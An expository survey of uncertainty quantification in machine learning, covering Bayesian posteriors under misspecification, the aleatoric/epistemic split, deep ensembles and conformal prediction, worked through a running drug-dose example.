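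A relation that lies outside the model family is harder to guard against. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove that under certain conditions the posterior then concentrates around the available model closest to the truth. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the model's density. The posterior concentrates because small differences in probability compound, as in the two-line example. A model that makes each observation slightly more probable than its rivals do will have a much higher posterior probability after thousands of observations, even if all the models are wrong.

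The closest model may be good enough for some purposes. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normal noise can still recover the regression curve. But the posterior narrows even when the closest model is poor.

Suppose the drug's effect levels off at dose 10, so that the average fall is 22 mmHg at every higher dose. If all the training patients took 10 or less, their records look linear and the line still predicts 32 for B. With twenty patients, B's 90% interval would contain the outcome in about 50% of repeated studies. With 2,000 patients and the same spread of doses, the interval would narrow to ±6.6 around the same wrong prediction, so coverage would drop to about 20%.

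*Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Conditional Moment Models* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a simulation, for intervals around a parameter instead of a prediction. The 90% credible sets of a misspecified model had 86% coverage with 250 observations and 80% with 1,000, while those of a correct model stayed near 90%. With only 100 repetitions, the drop from 86% to 80% could be chance, but the gap between 80% and 90% is too large for that. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level even when a wrong model identifies the right quantity, because the spread of the posterior need not match the real variation of the estimate.

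*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes a posterior that scores a whole mixture of models by its combined prediction, instead of weighting each model by its own fit. Suppose the doctor fixes the noise variance at 16 when the true value is 36. An ordinary posterior settles on a single line. A mixture of lines whose heights vary with a variance of 20 would give the correct total of 36, and the new posterior moves towards such mixtures. When the model is correct, the new posterior behaves much like an ordinary one. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie and Sharrock, 2026) derives an approximation that makes it easier to sample from. However, the new posterior would not help patient B if the effect levels off, because a straight line predicts every recorded outcome as well as possible.

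### Approximate posteriors for neural networks

A neural network may have millions of weights, so nobody can solve the integral exactly except for the simplest networks. Instead, software draws a limited number of weight settings from an approximate posterior and averages their predictions. Several methods do this, all of them imperfectly.

Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the possible weight settings in small random steps, chosen so that in the long run the time spent in each region is proportional to its posterior probability. With unlimited time, it would be exact. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues mention in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) that researchers have recently run one such method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on modern architectures. It still requires a lot of computation, and variants that reduce this by using only part of the data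 at each step are less exact.

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained network, at a peak of the posterior, and fits a normal distribution that matches the curvature there. This would be exact for the doctor's line, whose posterior is normal. But a neural network's posterior can have many separate peaks, and the approximation describes only one. Practitioners also often apply it to the last layer alone, which treats all the earlier layers as known.

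Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. The usual choice gives each weight its own independent normal distribution, which ignores the correlations between weights. In the dose example, if the doctor writes the line as a + b × dose, the posterior correlation between a and b is −0.93, because a steeper line needs a lower intercept to pass through the same data. The best independent approximation reduces the epistemic variance at dose 15 from 20.8 to 7.0, and B's interval shrinks from ±10.0 to ±7.9. At dose 5, where the data are, the interval hardly changes. The doctor could avoid the problem by measuring doses from their average, but there is no similarly simple fix for a large network.

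Variational neural networks have a similar weakness. Citing earlier work, *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) reports that these networks often underestimate uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. To address this, it places the prior on the distribution that produced the data instead of on the weights.

Monte Carlo dropout needs the least computation of these methods. Many networks are already trained with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step. The user leaves it on when making predictions and runs the same case through the network perhaps fifty times. For networks that output both a mean and a variance, *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses the average of the variances as the aleatoric estimate and the variance of the means as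 the epistemic one. The results only loosely reflect the posterior, since the user chooses what share of units to switch off. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, find that this choice can strongly affect the quality of the epistemic estimate.

Many researchers also treat an ensemble of separately trained networks as a sample from an approximate posterior.

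Uncertainty about the weights differs from uncertainty about the prediction. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the output. For this reason, *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the posterior variance of the weights should stay above zero even as the variance of the predictions vanishes with more data.

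### The split for categories and its critics

When the outcome is a category, such as a diagnosis, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, p₂, … is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. It divides in much the same way as the variance:

H( Y | x, D ) = E[ H( Y | x, θ ) | D ] + I( Y ; θ | x, D )

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions and serves as the aleatoric part. The second term is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, and serves as the epistemic part. It measures how much, on average, learning the right model would reduce the uncertainty about this case.

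Suppose two equally plausible models estimate the risk that a lesion is malignant. If both give 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) questions whether the aleatoric and epistemic parts deserve their names. A learner who knows nothing about a lesion might consider every risk between 0 and 1 equally plausible. The epistemic part, measured by mutual information, is then only 0.28 bits, against 0.72 for the aleatoric part, although one would expect it to be as large as possible. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when the learner is sure that the risk is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, and such a learner already knows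 a lot. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models more than ignorance.

They also object that the result depends on where the plausible risks lie. A range from 0.3 to 0.7 gives 0.04 bits of epistemic uncertainty, but an equally wide range from 0 to 0.4 gives 0.07.

Their most general objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of an epistemic and an aleatoric part. Before any data arrive, both the total and the epistemic part should ideally be at their maximum. If they share a scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even when the outcome is very noisy. The aleatoric part is only the learner's current estimate of the noise, which is less reliable when the learner knows little.

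How serious this is depends on what the number is used for. For the ignorant learner, 0.28 bits correctly measures how much learning the right model would sharpen the prediction, but it is a poor measure of how little the learner knows. Even the first use requires a correct prior and likelihood, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reaches a related conclusion by another route. Mutual information is the model's estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, though many people read it as the true amount. The paper shows that this estimate can be far off even in very simple problems where exact inference is possible. Some earlier experiments had suggested that it would have been more accurate to assume that all the uncertainty would disappear. Yet choosing new training cases by their mutual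 information works better in practice than choosing them by total entropy, probably because mutual information is a better guide to how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters than to the effect of unlimited data.

Other researchers have looked for replacements, but none is clearly best so far. Schweighofer and colleagues derive nine entropy-based measures, which differ in which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the unknown truth. They find that the best choice varies with the task and the way of sampling the posterior. Another option is to keep only a set of plausible models instead of a distribution over them, which avoids having to decide how probable each one is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, built both representations from the same network outputs. Neither was consistently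 better, and the ranking depended on the uncertainty measure used with each.

### Tests of the split in practice

The entropy formula, though flawed, might still separate the two kinds of uncertainty well enough to be useful. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) on two collections of labelled photographs, the large ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. They reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods, twelve of which produce a distribution over predictions that the formula can split. For each of these twelve, they checked whether the images with high aleatoric estimates also had high epistemic estimates.

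The two estimates were mostly highly correlated. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the ImageNet training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of 0.45 at most. When they paired an ordinary network's entropy with a separate measure of distance from the training data, the correlation was only 0.15.

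Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting where human annotators disagree. Estimates of total uncertainty did better than either component. When the networks could decline to answer on the most uncertain images, nearly all the methods did well, but few beat an ordinary network.

de Jong and colleagues object that correlation alone doesn't prove failure. If noisy cases really are the ones the model knows least about, two accurate estimates have to correlate. They therefore changed one source at a time. Retraining on between 1% and 100% of the data should move only the epistemic estimate, and shuffling a growing share of the labels should move only the aleatoric one.

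On ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch passed half of this test. Its epistemic estimate was almost uncorrelated (0.015) with the accuracy lost to shuffled labels. Its aleatoric estimate should also have been uncorrelated with the accuracy changes caused by dataset size, but the absolute correlation was 0.95. Networks that started from the same pretrained weights did much worse, with the two estimates almost completely mixed up. Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may partly explain their result.

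Wimmer and colleagues had also varied the amount of data, and their aleatoric estimates fell with more data in three of four cases, whereas those of de Jong and colleagues rose on CIFAR-10. The difference may be because de Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when there were fewer images, which can make a network overconfident on small datasets. In both studies, the estimate of supposedly irreducible noise depended on the number of training images.

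*JUCAL* (2026), which adjusts the epistemic and aleatoric estimates of ensembles jointly, reports more encouraging results. With its larger ensembles, the epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets as training data grew, while the aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic decrease.

None of these studies could compare an estimate with the true epistemic uncertainty of a case, because nobody knows it for real photographs. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, used synthetic outcomes instead. They kept the features of 13 real datasets and generated numerical outcomes from known distributions over functions, with known noise. This let them compute the correct posterior for each of 312 tasks and compare 17 methods with it.

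The aleatoric estimates had rank correlations with the true values of between 0.42 and 0.86, and the epistemic estimates between 0.16 and 0.69. The true noise and the true posterior variance were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average. After allowing for this, Wizgall and colleagues found less mixing of the two parts than the 2024 benchmark had suggested. Their tasks all have numerical outcomes, so the finding may not hold for image classification.

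They also found that every method's epistemic estimate matched the variance of the correct posterior better than it matched the full epistemic error, which includes how far the deployed prediction is from the correct posterior's mean. For squared error,

epistemic error = posterior variance + (prediction − posterior mean)²

where the posterior is the correct one. Suppose the doctor used a model that ignores the dose and predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for everyone. With the noise still set at 4, that model's own posterior would give an epistemic variance of only 0.8 for patient B. The correct posterior, over lines, has its mean at 32 and a variance of 20.8, so the true epistemic error is 20.8 + 20², or about 421.

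## The ensemble position: measuring disagreement among trained models

Nobody can calculate the posterior of a large neural network exactly, and every approximation leaves something out. An ensemble avoids the calculation. The analyst trains several models, gives each of them the new case, and measures how far apart their predictions are. The predictions should differ only where the training data are consistent with more than one answer.

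The case for ensembles is largely practical. Anyone who can train one network can train five by changing only the random seed, and the five can train at the same time on separate machines. Ensembles also don't require a prior over millions of individually meaningless weights. According to *Lost in the Folds* (2026), they have often given better uncertainty estimates than approximate Bayesian methods such as Monte Carlo dropout, and *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes them as a long-standing strong baseline. However, training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one.

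### Ways to make the members differ

The meaning of the spread depends on why the members differ. In the bootstrap, they differ because each is fitted to a different sample of the data. The doctor draws twenty records at random from the original twenty, putting each one back before the next draw, fits a line to them, and repeats this a few hundred times. A typical sample contains about thirteen of the twenty patients, some more than once. The resulting lines vary roughly as they would if the doctor could recruit twenty new patients each time. Their predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.9 mmHg for patient A and 4.6 for patient B, the square roots of the epistemic variances 0.8 and 20.8 in the Bayesian calculation.

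Changing the random seed changes the training run but not the data. A neural network starts from random weights and processes the cases in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Changing the seed would produce no spread for the doctor's line, because least squares has a single solution and every run finds it.

The analyst can also vary the type of model. Suppose no training patient took more than dose 10, and the doctor fits both a straight line and a curve that levels off at that dose. Both fit the records equally well and predict a fall of 12 mmHg for A, but for B the line predicts 32 and the curve 22. Bootstrapping or changing the seed would not have revealed this doubt about the model family, and the doctor sees it only because they thought of the second formula. Such choices can matter far more than sampling. In the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and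 colleagues, with 10,000 training patients, varying the model type, data handling and hospital together made the range of a patient's risk estimates about ten times as wide.

Cross-validation, a common way to test a model, also produces several models. *Lost in the Folds* lists recent medical imaging studies that interpret the disagreement among these models as epistemic uncertainty, often as if the models were an ordinary ensemble trained with different seeds. In five-fold cross-validation, the doctor would fit five lines, each to sixteen of the twenty patients. Any two lines share twelve patients, so they agree too closely. Their spread would be roughly 0.5 mmHg for A and 2.5 mmHg for B, little more than half the bootstrap figures.

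### Deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) made training with different random seeds the standard way to build an ensemble of neural networks. They usually trained five networks, each on the whole dataset. Each network predicted a probability distribution for the outcome instead of a single value. For numerical outcomes, it output a mean and a variance, and was trained with a loss that is high when the prediction gives the actual outcome a low probability. They also tried adding training examples slightly altered to be hard for the network, but this helped only on some datasets.

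In their experiments, the bootstrap made the predictions worse. A bootstrap sample of a large dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and deep networks usually do better with more data. A model with a single best solution needs the bootstrap to produce any variation, but a neural network has many good solutions, and different seeds already lead to different ones.

On ten datasets with numerical outcomes, the ensemble gave the actual outcomes at least as much probability as Monte Carlo dropout and another approximate Bayesian method did, though its point predictions were slightly less accurate on some datasets. On ImageNet, one network misclassified 22.2% of the images, five together 19.1% and ten together 18.7%. The probabilities improved too, and most of the gain came from the first five networks.

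Few researchers have since disputed that averaging several networks improves predictions. The dispute is over what the disagreement among them measures.

### The mixture and the spread

A deep ensemble gives two numbers that are easy to confuse. The ensemble's own prediction is the average of its members' distributions, called a mixture. If member m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², then

variance of the mixture = average of the σₘ² + variance of the μₘ

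The first term on the right is the members' estimate of the noise, and the second is the ensemble spread, which does not include noise. The equation is the variance formula from the Bayesian section with the ensemble members in place of the posterior.

If the doctor knows the noise variance, the mixture of bootstrapped lines gives about the same 90% intervals as the Bayesian calculation, ±6.7 mmHg for patient A and ±10.0 for patient B. If the doctor treated the spread among the lines as the whole uncertainty, the intervals would be ±1.5 for A and ±7.5 for B. Those intervals would contain the outcome for only about 28% of patients like A and 78% of patients like B, rather than the intended 90%.

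Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe the common shortcut of training several networks that give only point predictions and treating the variance among those predictions as the uncertainty. They tried this with five networks on twenty noisy points from a cubic curve, and it did worse than training networks that also learned the noise variance.

Suppose each ensemble member learns to predict the likelier side of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. After enough tosses, every member predicts heads, so they don't disagree, but the prediction is wrong 49% of the time. Members that predict probabilities avoid this problem. Each gives heads a probability of about 0.51, and the mixture has almost one bit of entropy, all of it in the noise term. The spread is still zero, which is correct because there is nothing left to learn about the coin.

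The spread is also imprecise when there are few members. If the true spread for patient B is 4.6 mmHg, five bootstrapped lines will give a value below 1.9 or above 7.0 about one time in ten. Some analysts prefer the range from the lowest prediction to the highest, which Wang and colleagues used to build their sets of plausible probabilities. But adding members can only widen the range, whereas the variance settles near a fixed value.

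### Approximate Bayes or variation in training

Many researchers regard an ensemble's members as a sample from a posterior. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treats deep ensembles as a simple and effective approximation to Bayesian averaging. One argument for this view is that networks trained from different seeds can settle at different peaks of the posterior, while the Laplace approximation and variational inference often describe only one. An ensemble may therefore approximate the true posterior better than these more explicitly Bayesian methods.

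Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and as data accumulate, it gives nearly all the weight to the best one. An ensemble keeps weighting its members equally. In the earlier example of two candidate lines, the posterior ended up almost entirely on the steeper one, but an ensemble would still average the two. Equal weighting is a mistake if the steeper line is right, but may be an advantage if the truth lies between them.

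A random seed has no obvious connection with a posterior, and Young works out the relation exactly for linear models with more parameters than training cases. Many parameter settings then fit noiseless data perfectly. Training adjusts only those combinations of parameters that affect the predictions for the training cases, and all other combinations keep their random starting values. If the starting values have standard deviation α, and a Bayesian's prior for the parameters has standard deviation τ, then for any new case that the data leave undetermined

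ensemble variance / posterior variance = (α / τ)²

An analyst who draws the starting values from the prior therefore gets the correct posterior variance. Otherwise, the ensemble's variance can be too large or too small by any factor, depending on a setting of the training software. In a test with 60 parameters and 20 cases, the variance among 256 trained models matched Young's formula with a median error of 1.9%.

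Training can also remove the spread while the uncertainty remains. Young added noise to the hidden-bit problem, so that the outcome at 1 matches the bit 90% of the time. The training data contain no information about the bit, so the epistemic uncertainty at 1 stays at 0.368 nats (0.53 bits) regardless of training time. The disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, when all eight had learned the same correct prediction, a probability of 50%. In a sample from the posterior, some members would have predicted 10% and others 90%. The proof applies to networks trained across many versions of a problem, where the best answer is an average over the possibilities consistent with the data. It does not cover an ensemble trained once on one dataset, which is closer to the linear example.

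Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend ensembles without requiring the members to be posterior samples. They prove that the disagreement among bootstrapped models approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow, provided that the model family contains the truth and the data can identify the parameters. They then split the bootstrap disagreement into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to the seeds, and measure both on four datasets of photographs, skin lesions and news articles. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks on the full data and ten more on each of ten resampled versions.

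On average, the resampling part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced the seed part well, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture most of a quantity that approximates the Bayesian one.

However, the experiments do not match the proof well. The proof concerns models with one best solution, such as the doctor's line, for which the seed part is zero, while the experiments use networks for which it is the larger part. Jain and Bates acknowledge that their assumptions about the model family and the parameters are doubtful for deep networks. They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would. That makes sense for the seed part, which averages out as members are added, but variation that more computing can remove is hard to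 describe as ignorance about the patient.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found another difference between deep ensembles and exact Bayesian inference. In their example of exact inference, the variance was higher for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones, even after they allowed for the noise. Their deep ensembles showed almost no such difference when the average single-model uncertainty was the same. The researchers take no position on whether ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging in general, but conclude that the approximation is biased and that the ensemble members are not true posterior samples.

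The posterior interpretation is therefore justified for an ensemble designed to support it, with starting values drawn from the prior and a matching training procedure. The spread of an ordinary deep ensemble measures how much predictions vary between training runs. This variation may well be larger where the data are less informative, but it has no fixed scale.

### Errors that all members share

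In the example where the drug's effect levels off at dose 10, the bootstrapped lines overestimate patient B's average fall by about 10 mmHg, more than twice their spread of 4.6. With 2,000 patients, the spread would be under 0.5, but the error would still be about 10.

An exact identity explains why the spread misses this. For any case,

squared error of the averaged prediction = average squared error of the members − variance among the members

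The variance measures how much averaging improves on a typical member, not how much error is left. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which uses ensembles to forecast El Niño, relies on the same identity for probabilities. Suppose two models estimate the risk that a lesion is malignant at 0.1 and 0.9, and it turns out to be malignant. The models' squared errors average 0.41, while the averaged prediction has a squared error of 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the variance. If both models had predicted 0.1, the variance would have been zero and the squared error 0.81.

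Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that error shared by an ensemble's networks can also be mistaken for noise in the data. They trained an ensemble on synthetic data from a curve that was hard to learn in one region, where there was almost no noise. Regularisation, which discourages complicated fits during training, led the networks to miss the curve there in the same way. The networks therefore disagreed little, and because each one also estimated the noise from its own errors, the noise estimate was too high.

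The same would happen to an ensemble of the earlier models that ignore the dose and predict a fall of 12 mmHg for everyone. If they estimated the noise from their errors, they would count the variation due to dose as noise and estimate a noise variance of about 32 instead of 16. The spread would be only about 1.3 mmHg, even for patient B.

Jiménez and colleagues also measured how much variation an ensemble misses, leaving bias aside. They drew twenty fresh datasets from the synthetic distribution and trained ten networks on each. The variation among all 200 networks was larger than the spread of an ordinary ten-member ensemble, which reflected only the random seeds. Bootstrap ensembles also underestimated the variation. Jain and Bates found that seeds contribute more variation than resampling the data does, which is somewhat reassuring for deep networks but not for a model such as the doctor's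 line, whose variation comes entirely from resampling.

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Treating the spread as a lower bound is a sensible habit, but it is not guaranteed to be one, since a large α makes it too wide in Young's linear example. Checking for bias is harder for patient B, because held-out patients on ordinary doses would not reveal that the effect levels off. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace slow engineering simulations, also warns that highly correlated members give narrow estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

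### Larger models

Abe and colleagues asked whether an ensemble provides anything that a single larger network does not. They compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that predicted about equally well. Both had a Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.210 on a newer and harder set. For each photograph, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one small network. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on the first set and 0.76 on the second, about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles. By the identity above, the disagreement among members is the expected gain from averaging them. Members therefore tend to disagree on the photographs that a larger network would handle better than a small one.

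Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, partly because a single network that performs as well is not always easy to build. A single network also has no spread of predictions, so it cannot replace an ensemble for separating disagreement from noise. But they also advise caution about using ensembles for this purpose, because they found that the disagreement depends closely on how uncertain the individual members are.

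The spread can also shrink as models grow. Kirsch starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If each member is the average of 25 independently bootstrapped lines, the spread for patient B falls from 4.6 to about 0.9 mmHg, though the doctor has learned nothing new about dose 15. Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, first treating each as a separate member, then averaging them in groups of up to twelve. Larger groups disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data, and their disagreement was worse at detecting those photographs.

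Kirsch found a similar effect when making the individual networks wider. In ten-member ensembles trained on handwritten digits, accuracy stayed about the same as the networks widened, while disagreement fell, even on images that were not digits. One possible explanation is that a wide network already averages many internal predictors, as an ensemble does. In support of this, Kirsch extracted ten subnetworks from one wide network and recovered much of the disagreement of a full ensemble, but says this does not prove the explanation. Despite their lower disagreement, the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. This is possible because the task depends only on which images have higher uncertainty, not on how high it is.

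More recently, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found little disagreement among standard-sized networks that make predictions from data about connected items. Separately trained members converged to very similar functions and agreed even on shifted data where their errors grew. There, the ensemble improved on a single network's log-probability score by less than 3%. On one dataset, a different kind of model with much more epistemic uncertainty scored better, which suggests that the members' agreement was unwarranted.

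### Repeated samples from one language model

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different answers. Twenty answers from one model all come from the same set of weights, so they don't form an ensemble. In the earlier notation, they are draws of y from p(y | x, θ) for a single θ, whereas an ensemble compares the distributions for several values of θ.

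Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to one diagnosis and 0.3 to another. Twenty samples from it will split about fourteen to six, and drawing more will only estimate the 0.7 more precisely. Sampling from this model cannot show that a second model, trained separately on the same records, might have given the first diagnosis a probability of 0.2.

The variation among samples also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. If the diagnosis is a single draw, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the first diagnosis from 70% of the samples to about 84%. At temperature zero, every sample gives the same diagnosis, like the coin predictors that always choose heads. Changing the temperature does not change the model's weights or what it has learned about the disease.

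Repeated samples still show how a model divides its probability among the possible answers. That division can reflect missing information as well as noise in the outcome. Each of Young's fully trained networks gave a probability of 50% largely because the data did not reveal the hidden bit, so samples from any one of them would have varied widely even though the eight networks agreed. Variation among samples therefore estimates the total uncertainty in one model's predictive distribution, but cannot show how much of that uncertainty another training run would change. Measuring that requires querying separately trained models, and even those may share errors if they were trained on much the same text.

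## Whether the uncertainty belongs to the individual case or to the average

The doctor has two 90% intervals for patient B. Split conformal prediction gives 32 ± 6.9 mmHg, and the Bayesian calculation gives 32 ± 10.0 mmHg. Both 90% figures are correct in the dose example, where the relation is linear and the noise is normal. The intervals differ because the conformal 90% is a share of all the patients who might arrive, while the Bayesian 90% refers to patients on dose 15.

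Over repeated studies, the prediction error at dose 15 has a standard deviation of about 6.1 mmHg. A margin of ±6.9 mmHg therefore contains the outcome for only about 74% of patients like B, who are on that dose, compared with 91% of patients like A, who are on dose 5. The average across all patients is still 90% because so few are on dose 15.

Even the 74% is an average over all the lines the doctor might have fitted. The interval covers about 92% of patients on dose 15 if the fitted line is exactly right there, but about 68% if the line is 5 mmHg too high, and the doctor can't tell which is closer to the truth.

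Barber and colleagues point out that a patient in this position is not helped when someone else's very precise prediction makes up for her poor one. Some medical writers nevertheless describe conformal prediction as if it solved her problem. Jessica Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends the method for producing "personalized measures of uncertainty". The mistake is easy to make because the method uses the patient's own features to construct the set, but the 90% does not refer to patients with those features.

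### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every dose

Vladimir Vovk (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) proved that the guarantee B wants is out of reach without assumptions about the distribution. As Barber and colleagues restate the theorem, suppose a method has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every possible distribution. Then, whatever the actual distribution,

E[ length of C(x) ] = ∞

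at almost every x that is not an atom. An atom is a single feature value that has positive probability, such as a tablet strength that many patients take.

To see why, suppose doses vary continuously and a second population is identical to the first except in a very narrow window around dose 15. Only one patient in a million falls inside the window, but outcomes there are spread evenly across a range of 1,000 mmHg. No real drug behaves like this, but a guarantee that covers every distribution must also hold for this one.

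The chance that any of the doctor's thirty-nine patients falls inside the window is about 0.004%, so the records almost certainly look the same in both populations, and the method has to treat them alike. In the second population, 90% coverage inside the window requires intervals that average at least 900 mmHg. The method must therefore produce intervals of about that length at dose 15 in the first population too, where they are absurdly long. The 1,000 was arbitrary, and a larger range would require even longer intervals, so no finite length is enough.

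The exception for atoms is useful when there are few features. If the drug comes only in tablets of 5, 10 and 15 units, the doctor can calibrate separately at each dose that has at least nine calibration patients. The exception is much less useful when the records include age, weight and a dozen blood tests, because almost no two patients then have the same features.

Assumptions also help. Barber and colleagues mention research, including Lei and Wasserman's own paper, that assumes the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the features. A method can then learn about one patient from others with similar features, and conditional coverage approaches the target as the data grow. This assumption is reasonable for a drug, since patients on dose 14.9 should respond much like those on 15. But the result holds only in the limit of large samples, and the doctor has no patients near dose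 15.

### Coverage for every large subgroup

A hospital might accept a weaker guarantee than 95% coverage for every kind of patient. Barber and colleagues consider requiring 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, whatever combination of features defines it. Some rare kinds of patient could still get poor intervals.

A crude way to get 95% coverage in every subgroup that contains at least 10% of the population is to give every patient a 99.5% interval. At most 0.5% of all patients then have outcomes outside their intervals. Even if all of them belonged to one subgroup containing 10% of the population, they would be only 5% of that subgroup. In general, marginal coverage of 1 − αδ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every subgroup with a population share of at least δ.

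The paper's main theorem is that, when the feature distribution has no atoms, no method can give essentially shorter intervals on average than this. With normal noise, a 99.5% interval is about 43% longer than a 95% one, and the split method needs at least 199 calibration patients to produce it, compared with 19 for the 95% interval. If the doctor in the example wanted 90% coverage in every such subgroup, the overall target would be 99%, and the margin would grow from ±6.9 to about ±10.8 mmHg for everyone, including patient A, whose interval was already wide enough.

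The guarantee is difficult to meet because it must hold for every group. If a method misses the outcome for 1% of all patients, a group made up of those patients and enough others to reach 10% of the population has a miss rate of 10%, twice the permitted 5%. The patients' features could define such a group even if nobody can tell from them who will be missed. When the features are continuous, no finite dataset can rule out a population in which tiny differences between patients determine the outcome, and therefore whom the method misses.

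### Groups named in advance

Nobody is likely to care about a subgroup assembled in this way. A patient wants the interval to be reliable for people who resemble her, so an obvious solution is to decide in advance which groups matter. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, considered dividing the patients into separate groups and running the conformal calculation within each one.

Suppose a large hospital has 1,000 calibration patients, 50 of whom took doses above 12. The margin for new patients in that dose range is the 46th smallest of those 50 patients' errors, and coverage among the new patients is at least 90%. But every group needs its own calibration data. None of the nineteen calibration patients in the original example took a dose above 12, so for patient B the method would return every possible outcome. That range is useless for treating her, but without further assumptions the data from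 those nineteen patients can't justify a narrower one at dose 15.

Patients usually belong to several groups at once; one may be over 60, diabetic and on a high dose. Barber and colleagues handle overlapping groups by computing a margin for each sufficiently large group that contains the patient and using the largest margin. The coverage guarantee holds for any collection of groups, but the intervals are short only if the collection is not too rich.

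They measure richness by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. If each group consists of everyone within some distance of a particular point, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one. The method gives nearly the best intervals of its type if the VC dimension is far below δn/(log n)², where n is the number of cases. Once the VC dimension reaches 2n + 2, no method that guarantees coverage in these groups for all exchangeable data can beat the crude solution. With 39 patients, it reaches that threshold of 80 when the doctor records 79 features per patient, which is not many for a hospital.

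Hullman also criticises some medical papers for considering only the simplest form of conformal prediction and then dismissing the method as unreliable for subsets of patients.

### Weighted coverage and the spread of miss rates

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès extended the idea from groups to weightings. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, explain the connection by rewriting conditional coverage. Let m(x) be the miss rate, the probability that the prediction set fails to contain the outcome of a patient with features x. Requiring m(x) ≤ α for almost every x is equivalent to requiring

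E[ f(X) × ( m(X) − α ) ] ≤ 0

for every function f that is never negative. Each f is a way of weighting the patients. If f is 1 for people over 60 and 0 for everyone else, the condition is ordinary coverage among the over-60s. If f equals the dose, a patient on dose 15 counts three times as much as one on dose 5, so the condition describes coverage in a population with more high-dose patients.

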